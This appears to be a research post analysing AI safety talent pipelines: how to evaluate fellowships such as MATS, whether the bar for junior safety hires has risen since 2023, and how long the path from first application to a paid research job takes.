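The proposed study is harder to carry out at MATS because no single score decides who gets in. Mentors choose fellows after seeing interviews and work tests, so a waitlisted applicant may be weaker than a fellow in ways that scores don't capture.

MATS does use a score cutoff earlier, to decide which applicants reach the mentors, but doesn't apply it strictly. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* lists 133 people who got through on a recommendation for a particular stream and 14 who got through on their coding test. Mentors later ranked 17% of the first group and 36% of the second. Passing the cutoff also gave people only about a one in six chance of an offer. If the fellowship raises the chance of a job by 15 percentage points, reaching the mentors raises it by about 2.5, and a study would need more than 6,000 people on each side of the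 cutoff to detect that.

Someone who has worked with ML4Good pointed out that a program may admit everyone above an absolute standard instead of filling a fixed number of places. They still expected little difference between the 15th and 16th candidates, and the comparison only requires that those candidates be similar.

### Speed, mentors and exceptional fellows

Kidd's main reply to the audit is that MATS aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not only to find people who would otherwise never have entered the field. MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants. Kidd presumes they would go elsewhere if they had a better option, because MATS pays less and is less prestigious than a full-time job at a good safety organisation. That is reasonable evidence that most fellows have no such job offer when they start, but it doesn't show how long they would have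 waited for one.

A study that counted jobs only once could miss this benefit. Suppose fellows typically find a job 10 months after the admission decision and near-misses after 16, but equal numbers of both are employed after three years. A count at three years would show no effect, although the program saved fellows six months. Thomas-Walters responded that programs could compare the time to first role in both groups. They would need to measure it from the admission decision, so that it includes the months spent in the fellowship and its extension phase. Some near-misses may start earning a research salary sooner than the fellows do.

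Other commenters wanted MATS to choose some fellows by lottery from among its best applicants, which would remove most doubts about whether those chosen and those not chosen were alike. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that MATS can't make them accept anyone. Good mentors are scarcer than good fellows, so even slightly worse matches could waste mentors' time. Kidd also thinks the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, which is a long wait if powerful AI is only a few years away.

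These are good reasons not to randomise a whole cohort. As Thomas-Walters pointed out, they are much weaker reasons not to look up what happened to people MATS has already rejected. A commenter who preferred a randomised trial worried that a program could run this retrospective study privately and publish only a flattering result. Publishing the plan in advance would make that harder.

A near-miss comparison may also leave out most of a program's impact, which could come from a few exceptional people. It covers people near the admission cutoff, and no rejected applicant closely resembles the best fellow in a cohort. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. If that is right, one fellow's career led to jobs for many other people, but a count of who is employed at eighteen months would record it as a single success.

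Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are the most likely to have succeeded without help, so a program may make the biggest difference to those who barely got in. Neither side has data. The near-miss comparison is better for deciding whether MATS should add ten places than whether it should exist. It is also more useful to an ordinary applicant, who is more likely to be near the cutoff than to found an organization like Apollo.

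### Would someone else have filled the post?

Even if a graduate got a job only because of a fellowship, the field may have gained little, because the employer might otherwise have hired someone just as good. Thomas-Walters therefore separated the graduate's prospects without the program from the employer's options without the graduate, and found that none of the 17 programs had published anything about the employers. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* makes the related point that a career change can be worth less than it seems when many people compete for the same role.

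A study comparing fellows with near-misses (applicants who narrowly missed a place) can't settle whether the fellows would have found these jobs anyway, and competition for jobs can distort its result. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 near-misses compete for 115 jobs. Without the program, each group would get about 57.5 jobs on average. With it, the fellows get 65 and the near-misses get 50. The study finds a 15-point effect, but the fellows gained only 7.5 points, all at the near-misses' expense, and the field is no larger. The result would be different if employers had posts they couldn't fill or created extra jobs when they met good candidates.

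A program may be useful to employers even if it adds nobody to the field. Months of supervised work give them better information than a CV does, and can save them the cost of finding and testing candidates. Thomas-Walters accepted this point and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. Programs could also ask them, at each hire, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if this candidate had not applied. The closest thing to such evidence that Thomas-Walters found was a report by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours of 15 headhunting placements where the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired.

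## Has the bar for junior hires risen since 2023, and why?

The bar has probably risen, but no employer or researcher publishes yearly data on what first-time hires had done before they got the job. The main evidence is two rounds of employer interviews by MATS, from early 2024 and late 2025, and what employers say they want may differ from whom they hire. Competition for research jobs has almost certainly grown, which can look much like a higher bar to a rejected applicant.

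### A higher bar or a longer queue?

Employers reportedly expect more evidence of independent work from first-time hires now than they did in 2023. Independent work means choosing a question, running the experiments and judging the results without close supervision. The evidence might be a paper, a public codebase or a reference from someone who watched the applicant do the work.

A newcomer's odds can fall even if the hiring bar stays the same. For example, if a team with one opening would take anyone who has led a solid paper, and two such people apply in 2023 but ten in 2026, each one's chance falls from 50% to 10%. If the bar rises, the team turns down people it would once have hired, and may leave the post empty. Sending more applications helps someone who meets the bar but faces more competition, while someone who falls short would do better to finish another project first.

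In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast from about January 2026, Kidd said hiring managers tell MATS that they have the money and a clear need to hire, "but people are not at our bar". This suggests that applicants must meet a minimum standard as well as compete with each other. It doesn't show that the standard was lower in 2023, and employers in most fields complain that good people are hard to find.

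### What safety teams wanted in 2024

For MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), published in May of that year, yams, Jones and colleagues (2024) interviewed 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others. They sorted the people whom safety teams hire into three types:

- Connectors link theoretical arguments about AI risk to experiments, and often start new research agendas. Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris are examples.
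- Iterators run experiments quickly on an existing agenda and use each result to choose the next experiment. Ethan Perez of Anthropic is the main example.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful managing people and projects.

Employers mostly wanted Iterators. Safety teams at the big AI companies had a backlog of experiments and not enough people to run them. The user yams added in the comments that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. Small organisations rarely wanted a Connector because in most of them the founder already was one. One interviewee complained about the number of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

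Employers differed in how much experience they required of new hires. The big companies were the keenest on experienced Iterators, and nearly all their roles required very strong software skills, since a weaker programmer could struggle with their large codebases. Small organisations wanted some experience but not necessarily a lot. yams and colleagues thought that someone with proven technical ability could become a useful researcher fairly quickly, given a problem to work on and a community to support them.

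The bar for junior hires at the AI companies was already high in early 2024, so if the overall bar has risen since then, smaller organisations had more room to raise theirs.

### What had changed by late 2025

John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in the last quarter of 2025. Teichman concluded that technical organisations had become "hyper-selective" and mostly hired people who needed little supervision, typically experienced researchers who could set their own agenda and contribute straight away.

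| Type | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 | What people expected next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Highest at AI companies and small organisations | Still the strongest for technical research | AI does more of the daily experimental work |
| Connector | Low, except for people with a strong record | Few openings, but more interest than before | Most technical organisations expected them to become more valuable within two years |
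| Amplifier | Highest at organisations with 10–30 staff | Growing, especially in governance | Kidd expected them to be the most wanted type within a year or two |

Teichman told a commenter that AI companies still wanted Iterators but were now looking for a mix of Iterator and Connector, or at least an Iterator with extreme "research taste", the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. Teichman considered research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop.

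Teichman's interviewees and Kidd disagree about whether Connectors or Amplifiers will gain most, but neither role is easy for a beginner to enter. Connectors usually need years of reading and argument before they produce anything useful, and Amplifiers usually learn to manage people on the job. Beginners have the best chance as Iterators, but employers expect AI to take over that work. After the 2024 interviews, MATS decided to favour Iterators in its admissions, partly because they were the easiest type to identify, train and place.

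80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), a separate survey of 38 organisation leaders, is consistent with Teichman's account. Several leaders said they would hire someone with one to three years of relevant experience plus a short course or fellowship, but not for technical AI research. Respondents also strongly urged applicants to publish their work, because employers need to see that they can do the job and will take the initiative.

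These sources are unreliable for measuring change. MATS spoke to different people in the two rounds and hasn't published how many held each view. Teichman describes the later findings as a synthesis of impressions and didn't formally check whether the 2024 conclusions still held. Neither round goes back to 2023. The finding that employers rely on fellowships to judge people also serves MATS's interests. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that most published evidence on hiring in the field comes from a few organisations, especially MATS.

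Still, small organisations would consider people with modest experience in 2024, and by late 2025 the typical technical employer wanted someone close to self-sufficient. I would be surprised if that change came only from differences in who responded.

### Too few supervisors

Teichman's explanation is that the field has too few senior researchers to supervise everyone it could afford to hire. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers.

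Employers are so selective because senior researchers have limited time to supervise. If a senior researcher can spare 12 hours a week, they can supervise twelve people who need an hour each or two who need six hours each. A beginner who needs six hours takes up the time that six more independent hires would need, so the beginner would have to be about six times as productive as each of them to be worth hiring. Extra money for salaries doesn't add supervision time, so an employer with plenty of funding may sensibly leave a post empty.

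Fast growth makes the shortage worse. According to Kidd, Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling each year and FAR.AI, a nonprofit, was doubling. If a team triples in a year and nobody leaves, two thirds of its members have been there for less than a year. Some of the new members will be experienced researchers, but they still have to learn how the team works before they can guide others. Kidd said fast-growing organisations therefore ask whether a candidate is worth the extra management, and whether that person could soon manage others.

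According to Kidd, one person on the Alignment Science team managed 18 people. Even if that manager spent an entire 40-hour week supporting them, each would get a little over two hours. In 2024, yams estimated that hiring one manager made room for 5 to 10 more Iterators. A team of 18 may be an extreme case, but a newcomer on one would need to work alone most of the time.

Supervisors were already scarce before 2025. A commenter on the 2024 interviews pointed out that Anthropic's interpretability team had just named managers as its most important hire and expected a lack of management capacity to limit its growth. yams and colleagues had set out to test the common claim that research leadership was the field's main constraint, and found it partly true, mostly for mid-sized organisations. This shortage explains why the bar is high, but it explains a rise only if the number of juniors has grown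 faster than the number of people able to supervise them. That is likely, because a fellowship trains a junior researcher in months, while a supervisor needs years of experience.

Fellowships also draw on the same senior people as junior hires do. MATS works with more than 50 mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and other organisations, according to its job advertisement *Program Talent Manager*. Mentoring fellows leaves these people less time for junior colleagues, although it may help their employers avoid a bad hire later.

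The shortage should ease as former fellows become senior, and some already lead teams. Organisations can also split supervision between research managers and people managers, as Kidd said Google does, so the best researchers don't have to do all of it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says a good research manager needn't be a great researcher, but that research managers are particularly hard to find.

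Some of the larger organisations in Teichman's interviews had room for more people but couldn't get approval for more posts, so supervision wasn't what limited their hiring. Teaching juniors to work independently wouldn't help them get hired there.

### Why references count for so much

An employer who can't provide much supervision also can't risk a bad hire, and it is hard to judge from an application whether someone can work independently. Teichman's interviewees said the strongest evidence is having worked with the candidate directly, followed by a recommendation from a researcher whose judgement the employer already trusts. They valued both above credentials, interviews and even publications.

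Ordinary academic references carry little weight because, as one interviewee put it, every professor claims to have brilliant students. A safety researcher who has supervised twenty fellows can rank each one against the others. Some organisations wanted fellowships to provide a standard written evaluation from each mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence.

Employers' reliance on references raises the bar most for people outside the usual programs. Someone who has taught themselves machine learning and written a good paper at home may be as capable as a MATS fellow, but nobody the employer knows has watched them work. Because fellowships are so hard to get into, many capable people never receive such a reference.

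A fellowship may not be enough either. Employers told Teichman that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well under close supervision, so they wanted longer periods of observation. Some also suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. These proposals conflict, and for applicants a four-week trial is much easier to fit around a job than a year of funded research.

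### How many people compete for each job?

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that research fellowships expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. MATS accounts for only about 250 a year. The total probably includes several hundred policy fellows, as well as participants in SPAR, whose organiser, Kairos (2026), expected to accept well over 500 people in the latest round alone. Some people attend more than one program in a year, and others go back to a degree, so the number looking for a technical research job at any one time is far below 2,000.

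About 600 people worked full-time at technical AI safety organisations in 2025, up from roughly 300 in 2022. The number grew by about 26% a year, close to the 25% that Kidd quoted for the whole field. At that rate, the field adds around 150 technical jobs a year, or one for every 13 to 17 fellows.

That ratio is almost certainly too pessimistic. The 600 includes only 40 people at Anthropic, which has probably hired more than that from its own fellowship since 2025. It also leaves out many university researchers who work on safety without using the label. If three quarters of MATS's 250 yearly fellows stayed in the field, they alone would need nearly 190 places, more than all the new jobs. Probably the field is bigger and growing faster than the count suggests, and many of the alumni MATS counts are living on grants and stipends.

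Other estimates are inconclusive. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the AI companies' safety staff might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists a reliable count for 2026 among the missing data.

It is clearer that the bar for junior hires has risen than how high it is now. Kidd put the growth in MATS applications at 40–70% a year. If applicants increase by 50% a year and jobs by 25%, the number of applicants per job rises by 20% a year, or 73% over three years. More recently, SPAR's applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Kairos says that many of the additional applications were weak, but that the number of strong ones also rose more slowly.

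Employers also don't list junior researchers among the people they struggle most to find. Leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours named chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and Europeans who know the field. Kairos argued in April 2026 that generalists had replaced researchers as the biggest gap. In the wider job market, employers in occupations with a surplus of applicants are likely to prefer experienced people, even when entry-level applicants are technically qualified, according to the UK government's *A snapshot of entry level hiring in the UK*. A surplus of good juniors could therefore raise the bar even without a shortage of supervisors.

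No safety organisation seems to have published how many people applied for a junior research post, reached an interview and got an offer. Such figures would show how competitive these posts are. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026), a recruitment post for Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, describes a process that usually takes at least two months. The team screens CVs and a short personal note, then holds a brief interview. A "fairly small number" of candidates go on to about four more interviews, and a "very small number" meet possible teams. These phrases are too vague to show whether the team hires one applicant in 50 or one in 500.

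### What job postings show

The longest record of vacancies comes from the 80,000 Hours job board. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (80,000 Hours, 2025) gives an average of 63 AI-related posts a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Żurek, 2026) covers the three years to March 2026. If both cover the same kinds of job, subtracting the posts from before 2025 leaves roughly 115 to 125 a month since then, which would mean vacancies have kept growing, but much more slowly than between 2023 and 2024. The board's staff have also become better at finding jobs to list, which may explain some of the growth.

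Of the 3,654 postings, 1,571 called for research skills, and 414 of those also called for policy skills. The remaining 1,157 come to about 390 a year, or one for every five or six fellows due to finish in 2026. These jobs span every level of seniority, and fellows compete for them with people already in the field. But employers fill many jobs without advertising, and one posting may lead to several hires.

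The board also sorts jobs by experience, and those figures are evidence against a rising bar. Between 2023 and early 2025, posts for junior (one to four years of experience) and mid-career (five to nine years) people grew the most. There were few posts for complete beginners, but that was already true in 2023. 80,000 Hours saw somewhat more senior posts in 2024 than in early 2023, and heard from employers who wanted very experienced people but might not advertise for them.

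Years of experience are a poor measure of the bar, however. Advertisements from 2023 and 2026 can both ask for two years of experience but attract very different hires if the later one also expects a first-author paper and a mentor's reference. The figures also combine research jobs with policy and operations jobs.

More recent data look worse for beginners but come from a single day. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers the 69 jobs that eight safety organisations were advertising on June 17. Only 6% (about four jobs) were open to early-career applicants, and 46% had a senior title, such as director or chief of staff.

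The 6% figure probably understates the share of jobs open to early-career applicants. A job counted as open to them only if its title contained a word like "junior" or "fellow", or if its description set a minimum of two years' experience or less. Only 11 of the 69 descriptions stated a minimum, with a median of four years. Roughly half the jobs had neither a senior title nor an early-career label, and a former fellow might reasonably apply for some of these, such as a "research engineer" post. Many of the jobs with senior titles aren't research jobs. Without a similar count from 2023, a scarcity of entry-level jobs in 2026 isn't evidence of a decline.

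Existing data could bring researchers much closer to an answer. Żurek obtained all 3,654 postings but analysed them by skill and type of employer, not by year and seniority. Researchers could read the descriptions of the technical research jobs and count, for each year, how often employers ask for publications, a PhD or the ability to lead a project. This would show what employers ask for publicly, but not whom they hire.

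### Has AI reduced junior hiring?

Teichman's interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years (between late 2027 and late 2030). Their reason was that a senior engineer notices when an AI system has designed a program badly and tells it what to fix, while a junior engineer often accepts the result, leaving tangled code that someone has to rewrite. The tools therefore make senior people much more productive, but unsupervised juniors who use them can create extra work for everyone else.

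The change had already begun when they said this. Some teams at frontier AI companies told MATS that their processes had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were moving toward AI agents that build entire features on their own. People still have to check the results, but a team with such agents may not need another person to run well-specified experiments, which is the traditional job of a junior Iterator.

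There is no sign so far that junior safety hiring at the AI companies has collapsed. Anthropic has almost certainly hired more fellows since 2025 than it did from its first cohort, even if it hires a smaller share of them. In July 2026, Google DeepMind was hiring for several safety roles and told applicants they didn't necessarily need to be experienced researchers, since some of the jobs depended more on engineering. But none of the companies publishes the number of junior safety researchers it hires each year, and some former fellows have PhDs or long careers, so a moderate fall in junior hiring could easily go unnoticed.

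Automation has changed what applicants must demonstrate. Farquhar and Shah write that Google DeepMind's safety team mostly cares how productive someone will be when using strong coding agents. The team allows them in every engineering interview and expects most candidates who choose not to use them to fail. In early 2024, candidates needed to write good code quickly, but noticing when an agent has measured the wrong thing may now matter more.

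The latest tools could help some newcomers. Kidd pointed out that nobody has many years of experience with them, and that a young person who uses them every day may be ahead of someone who has spent the past few years in an office without them. Kidd also expected the minimum technical skill needed for safety research to fall. The bar will probably fall for programming and rise for judgement, which is harder to learn from a course and harder to prove.

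AI agents may also make publications less convincing to employers. If an agent can run the experiments and draft the text, a competent paper is weaker evidence that its author could do the next one alone. Employers would then have another reason to rely on references from people who watched the candidate work, although Teichman's interviewees said they preferred references because supervisors are in short supply.

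A less visible change in safety work at the AI companies may matter as much. Teichman found that they treat safety research and building safety methods into products as separate jobs. Product work requires senior engineering skills, and the companies usually fill those jobs with existing staff, who already know the systems. Google DeepMind's safety team expects to spend a growing share of its effort putting its research into practice. If other teams do the same, more of their new jobs could be ones that few fellowship graduates can fill.

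### Signs that newcomers still get in

Several employers were still recruiting the kind of people in demand in 2024. Around December 2025, Apollo Research was looking for research scientists and engineers who thrive on fast empirical research, which is close to the definition of Iterator. Arcadia Impact's *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* describes a new alignment team in London that reached eight people within about four months and was hiring for two more roles. New teams create openings even when established organisations aren't growing, but they also need senior people to lead them.

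Funding has grown as well. Coefficient Giving has given Kairos $50 million for two years, one of its largest grants for bringing people into AI safety. The grant helps people seeking a place in a training program, but its benefit to graduates is less clear because most of the money pays for training, workshops and support for new projects. Unless it also produces supervisors and employers, it will increase competition for research jobs.

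The most direct evidence against a rising bar is that Kairos has shortened its estimate of how long the most promising people in its programs take to have an impact, from one to three years when it began in 2024 to about five to nine months now. If employers had become much more demanding of everyone, we would expect even the best participants to take longer. Kairos has also identified around 80 people who took full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after attending its programs.

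But Kairos describes a small group, perhaps the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top 30% of the student organisers in its Pathfinder program. Having an impact isn't the same as getting a salaried research job, and the 80 people include some in policy. Kairos mainly credits participants' greater sense of urgency, which has led some to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. People who take such risks can start sooner even if employers haven't lowered their standards.

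Selective hiring also affects some newcomers more than others. Someone who can already work independently, and has a mentor who will confirm it, may get an offer within months because such people are scarce. A competent fellow who still needs several hours of help a week might have found a place at a small organisation in early 2024, but is the most likely to have lost out since.

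## How long does the whole path take, and does the one-to-two-year estimate still hold?

One to two years is still a reasonable estimate of the time from first application to research salary, but only for people who get into a fellowship on their first or second attempt. Measured from the first day of study, the estimate can also hold for software engineers and people with a machine learning PhD, but a beginner who studies in the evenings will probably need two to four years. These figures come from study guides and program calendars, because no program seems to have published the median time its graduates took to find a first research job.

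### Where the estimate comes from

The estimate has no clear origin, and none of the main career guides gives it as a total for the whole path. The nearest match is in a guide by Gabriel Mukobi, who was then a student at Stanford. Mukobi's *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* (2022) divides the preparation into seven levels: the arguments about AI risk, Python, machine learning, deep learning, transformers, reimplementing papers and original experiments. Mukobi guessed that each would take at least 100 to 200 hours:

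*Study time* = 7 levels × 100–200 hours ÷ 10 hours a week = 70–140 weeks, or 16–32 months

Mukobi thought people were employable after the sixth level. Someone who started without knowing how to program would get there in 14 to 28 months, or in three and a half to seven months of full-time study. The first range is close to one to two years, but neither range includes the application process, the fellowship or the job search.

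The hour estimates are also very rough, as Mukobi said at the time. The sixth level includes reimplementing at least five papers, and a commenter pointed out that this allows only 10 to 20 hours for each. DeepMind had recently said it would probably want to interview anyone who could reproduce a typical paper in "a few hundred hours". At 200 hours each, five papers would take almost two years of evenings. The commenter concluded that people could work far more slowly than Mukobi suggested and still be useful to an employer.

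The other well-known guide from that year, Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), gives times only for separate stages. For example, replicating papers might take a couple of hundred hours, and an alignment course about five hours a week for eight weeks.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* gives "a year or two" as the time spent working as a research assistant to get into a machine learning PhD, not for the whole path. The PhD takes another four to six years, so this route takes five to eight years in all. Across all routes, 80,000 Hours says that exceptionally talented people have moved from other quantitative fields in less than a year, while others may need several years to build their skills. This range is worded the same way in the 2023 version, *New career review: AI safety technical research*, although employers have probably raised the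 bar for junior hires since then.

Older advice varied even more. 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) told software engineers to expect at least 200 hours of practice with machine learning. Its example was Daniel Ziegler, who decided in January 2018 to work on AI safety, studied reinforcement learning full-time for about six weeks, then interviewed with OpenAI's safety team and joined it. Another 80,000 Hours article, *AI safety researcher career review*, still called a PhD the usual first step, and pointed out that Ziegler's might have taken six years. But Ziegler's six weeks were not typical, because he was already a strong programmer who had left a PhD at Stanford, and the head of the safety team had advised him on what to learn.

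### What guides recommend now

Newer guides recommend less study and an earlier start on research. Mukobi's *ML Safety Research Advice* (2024) suggests one or two courses, followed by many small projects with a mentor or talented collaborators, and warns against studying too much. One of Mukobi's friends got into MATS in 2023 without a computer science degree, had GPT-4 write most of the code for their experiments, and did very well. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so Mukobi's first guide probably sets aside more hours for programming than most people need today.

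A more recent guide by a practitioner in Christchurch, *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, estimates that learning the skills and finding a job together take about a year. It recommends fellowships over degrees, which take longer and include material a researcher may never need.

Career advisers also give figures, though theirs cover policy and operations jobs as well as research. One adviser, who helps professionals move into work on AI risk, says people in the program typically take 6 to 18 months, and had just spoken to someone who needed two years. Another thinks efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can switch within three months. That isn't possible for a research job that starts with a fellowship, because the application process alone takes longer.

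### Two calendars for 2026–27

Applications to MATS for winter 2027 closed on September 6, 2026, and the program runs from January 19 to April 10, 2027. Fellows wait about four and a half months after the deadline for the program to start, and it lasts less than three months. If a six-month extension starts two weeks after the program ends, their funding runs until late October 2027, almost 14 months after the application deadline.

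Anthropic set an application deadline of October 18, 2026 for its January cohort. Those fellows work for four months and finish around May 2027, about seven months after the deadline. Applications are rolling, so people who apply early wait longer for the same start date.

The job search adds to this. The table shows the number of months from the deadline to the first research salary, both for fellows who have a job to go to when the funding ends and for those who need another five months to find one.

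| Route | Funding ends | Job already lined up | Five more months of searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four months | About May 2027 | 7 months | 12 months |
| MATS, no extension | April 2027 | 7 months | 12 months |
| MATS, six-month extension | Late October 2027 | 14 months | 19 months |
| MATS, twelve-month extension | Late April 2028 | 20 months | 25 months |

Five months may be too optimistic. In MATS's 2024 follow-up, 61% of respondents were working full-time on safety about five months after their extension, but few of them had a salaried job at an organisation. However, fellows can apply for jobs while they still have funding. Google DeepMind's safety team usually takes at least two months to hire someone, so a fellow who wants to go straight there from a six-month extension should apply by August 2027.

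A long path doesn't have to involve a long time without income. A software engineer who gets into MATS can keep their old job until January, then receive $19,200 during the program and about $46,000 during a six-month extension. They risk going without income during the preparation, if they leave a job to study, and in the months after the funding ends.

Kidd gives a range of 6 to 18 months for MATS's most important results, which are new organisations, leading roles at existing ones and research that shapes the field. For the winter 2027 cohort, that means October 2027 to October 2028, or 13 to 25 months after the application deadline. This range doesn't support the one-to-two-year estimate, despite being close to it, because Kidd wasn't describing first jobs. One fellow might start as a junior researcher in May 2027 and lead a team a year later, while another might found an organisation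 in October 2027 and have no salary yet.

### What a rejection adds

Being rejected by MATS once, or missing an application deadline, currently adds about four months, because the winter program starts 16 weeks after the autumn one did. Someone who applied by the autumn deadline of June 7, got in and took a six-month extension would have funding until mid-June 2027, a little over 12 months after that deadline. If MATS rejected them for the autumn but accepted them for the winter, the same route would last until late October 2027, between 16 and 17 months after the first deadline.

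Anthropic's last three cohorts start in May 2026, July 2026 and January 2027, so applicants may have to wait two to six months for another chance.

Several rejections in a row can use up the whole one to two years. Suppose an applicant applies to several fellowships in each round, and has a 30% chance of getting into at least one of them. With three rounds a year, the chance of a place is:

- 30% after the first round
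- 1 − 0.7² = 51% after two rounds
- 1 − 0.7³ = 66% after three rounds

So about a third of such applicants would still have no place after three rounds. An applicant who succeeds in the third round starts eight months later than one who succeeds in the first, and finishes a six-month MATS extension about 22 months after first applying. A five-month job search would bring the total to 27 months.

The 30% figure is invented, and it is high for most people. Only about 10% of returning applicants to MATS seem to have received an offer in summer 2026. Applicants' chances also differ, so an average of 30% would leave more than a third without an offer after three rounds, unless they improved between attempts.

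### Four starting points

Background mostly changes how much preparation someone needs before a program will accept them. The next table uses Mukobi's 2022 hours and leaves out the levels each person could skip. The lower figure for software engineers is instead the 200-hour minimum from 80,000 Hours' 2018 guide.

| Starting point | Study needed | Time at 10 hours a week | Shorter total | Longer total |
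|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate who can't program | 600–1,200 hours | 14–28 months | 21 months | 47 months |
| Software engineer | 200–1,000 hours | 5–23 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| Finished machine learning PhD | 100–200 hours | 2–5 months | 9 months | 24 months |
| Mid-career scientist who knows Python and basic machine learning | 400–800 hours | 9–18 months | 16 months | 37 months |

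The shorter total adds seven months to the quickest preparation, which covers the wait for a decision and the program itself, and assumes a job immediately afterward. The longer total adds 19 months to the slowest preparation, which also allows for a six-month extension and five months of job hunting. Both assume that a program accepts the person on the first attempt. A beginner who studied full-time could complete the path in 11 to 26 months, and anyone can save time by studying while they wait for a decision.

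**Undergraduates** have the longest path, but much of it overlaps with their degree. The Christchurch guide suggests living on a student loan while working through ARENA's free curriculum. A computer science student who already programs well is closer to the software engineer's row, though most will still finish the degree before taking a full-time job. A PhD makes the path much longer. Mukobi gives roughly four to six years in the United States and three to four in Britain and the rest of Europe, where students may need a master's degree first.

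**Software engineers** have the best chance of skipping the fellowship. 80,000 Hours tells strong engineers that they could apply for some research jobs now, even without a machine learning background. BlueDot Impact's *I'm an experienced SWE* suggests useful work that doesn't need deep knowledge of the subject, such as scaling an experiment from 1,000 examples to millions. An engineer who got a job this way after five months of evening study and a two-month hiring process would need only seven months.

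But some of this advice is out of date. 80,000 Hours still cites an Anthropic hiring manager who wanted to interview anyone who could write a complex new feature for a major machine learning library within a few weeks. Coding agents can now do much of that work, so it no longer shows that a candidate is exceptional. In the 2019 interview *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer*, Carey thought a couple of years as an engineer at Google, plus an interest in AI, gave someone "a fair chance" of a research engineering job at a top lab. Employers now put more weight on judgement about experiments.

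**People with a machine learning PhD** need the least preparation. They have spent years choosing research questions and working with little supervision, which is the experience employers say they want. They can also apply directly for research scientist posts, and may find a job in less than the nine months shown in the table. However, a doctoral student who attends MATS and then returns to university may not have a research salary for another three years, even if they spend all of that time on safety research.

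**Mid-career scientists** are the hardest to place, because their research experience is valuable but may be far from machine learning. Anthropic says it has had successful fellows from physics and mathematics. BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers were willing to accept an excellent record on similar projects outside the field, because few people have five years of experience in it. A physicist who has run large simulations may qualify sooner than the table suggests, while a field biologist may need to learn Python first.

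The best evidence on experienced people is discouraging, but it mostly concerns jobs other than alignment research. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 18 professionals who were trying to enter the field from areas such as technology, law, government and operations. They had an average of 15 years' experience, and 13 of them described it as the most complicated career move they had made. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, which would take up two thirds of a one-year plan. But the interviewers looked for people who were still trying to get in, so they would have missed anyone who had found a job quickly.

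### What personal accounts leave out

Most published stories are about people who succeeded. 80,000 Hours profiles Ziegler and others who joined leading labs by unusual routes, and it has an obvious reason to choose encouraging examples. People who give up after a year of rejections have less reason to write about it.

Recent accounts are also vague about time. The writer in Christchurch tells readers to expect about a year but doesn't give dates for their own career. BlueDot Impact first rejected them for a course. It later hired them as a facilitator, after they had taught its material at their university, but facilitating a course isn't a research job.

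Two other accounts end too early to show how long it takes to get a research salary. A data scientist wrote *An Outsider's Roadmap into AI Safety Research (2025)* only a month after deciding to switch. The blogger who spent about 60 hours applying to seven programs received several offers and accepted a fellowship, but that account ends before the job search.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* provides a useful correction because its interviews with experienced professionals include people who hadn't succeeded. One person had spent months sending out applications while publishing posts on AI safety. Another spent evenings and weekends developing evaluation tools without pay. At least three people with families to support had left stable, well-paid jobs. Most interviewees had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses, conferences and other preparation.

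One person who now works for a career advice organisation counted about 170 applications, conversations and projects before getting a position, equivalent to roughly three a week for a year. None of these accounts gives both the date of the first application and the date when paid technical safety research began.

### Who can plan on one to two years?

The one-to-two-year estimate holds for an engineer, a recent PhD graduate or a scientist with some machine learning experience who gets into a good fellowship within two rounds. With a six-month extension and a five-month job search, that person would start a research job about 19 months after first applying to MATS, or 23 months if rejected once. Someone whose fellowship leads straight to a job could finish in well under a year. With a twelve-month extension and a long search, the path would take slightly more than two years, but the person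 would spend most of that time doing funded research.

The one-to-two-year estimate doesn't fit people who start with an introductory programming course and ten free hours a week, or people who do a PhD along the way. It can also mislead people who are ready to apply, because the well-known fellowships reject around 95% of applicants, and some of them will never get a place. Others finish one fellowship and need a second before they find a job.

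The estimate is safest to use as a limit on how much time and money to risk before reconsidering. An engineer might apply in three rounds while keeping their current job, and leave it only for a funded place or a job offer. In 2019, Carey similarly advised people not to quit unless they could easily find another job.

A published median would make this decision much easier, but programs would have to calculate it carefully. If they asked only graduates who had found research jobs, the median would be too short because it would leave out everyone still looking. Suppose a program follows 100 applicants from the day they first apply. In the first year, 30 find research jobs. The program then loses touch with 20 of the others, and 20 of the remaining 50 find jobs in the second year. Of the 50 people known to have found jobs, 60% took less than a year.

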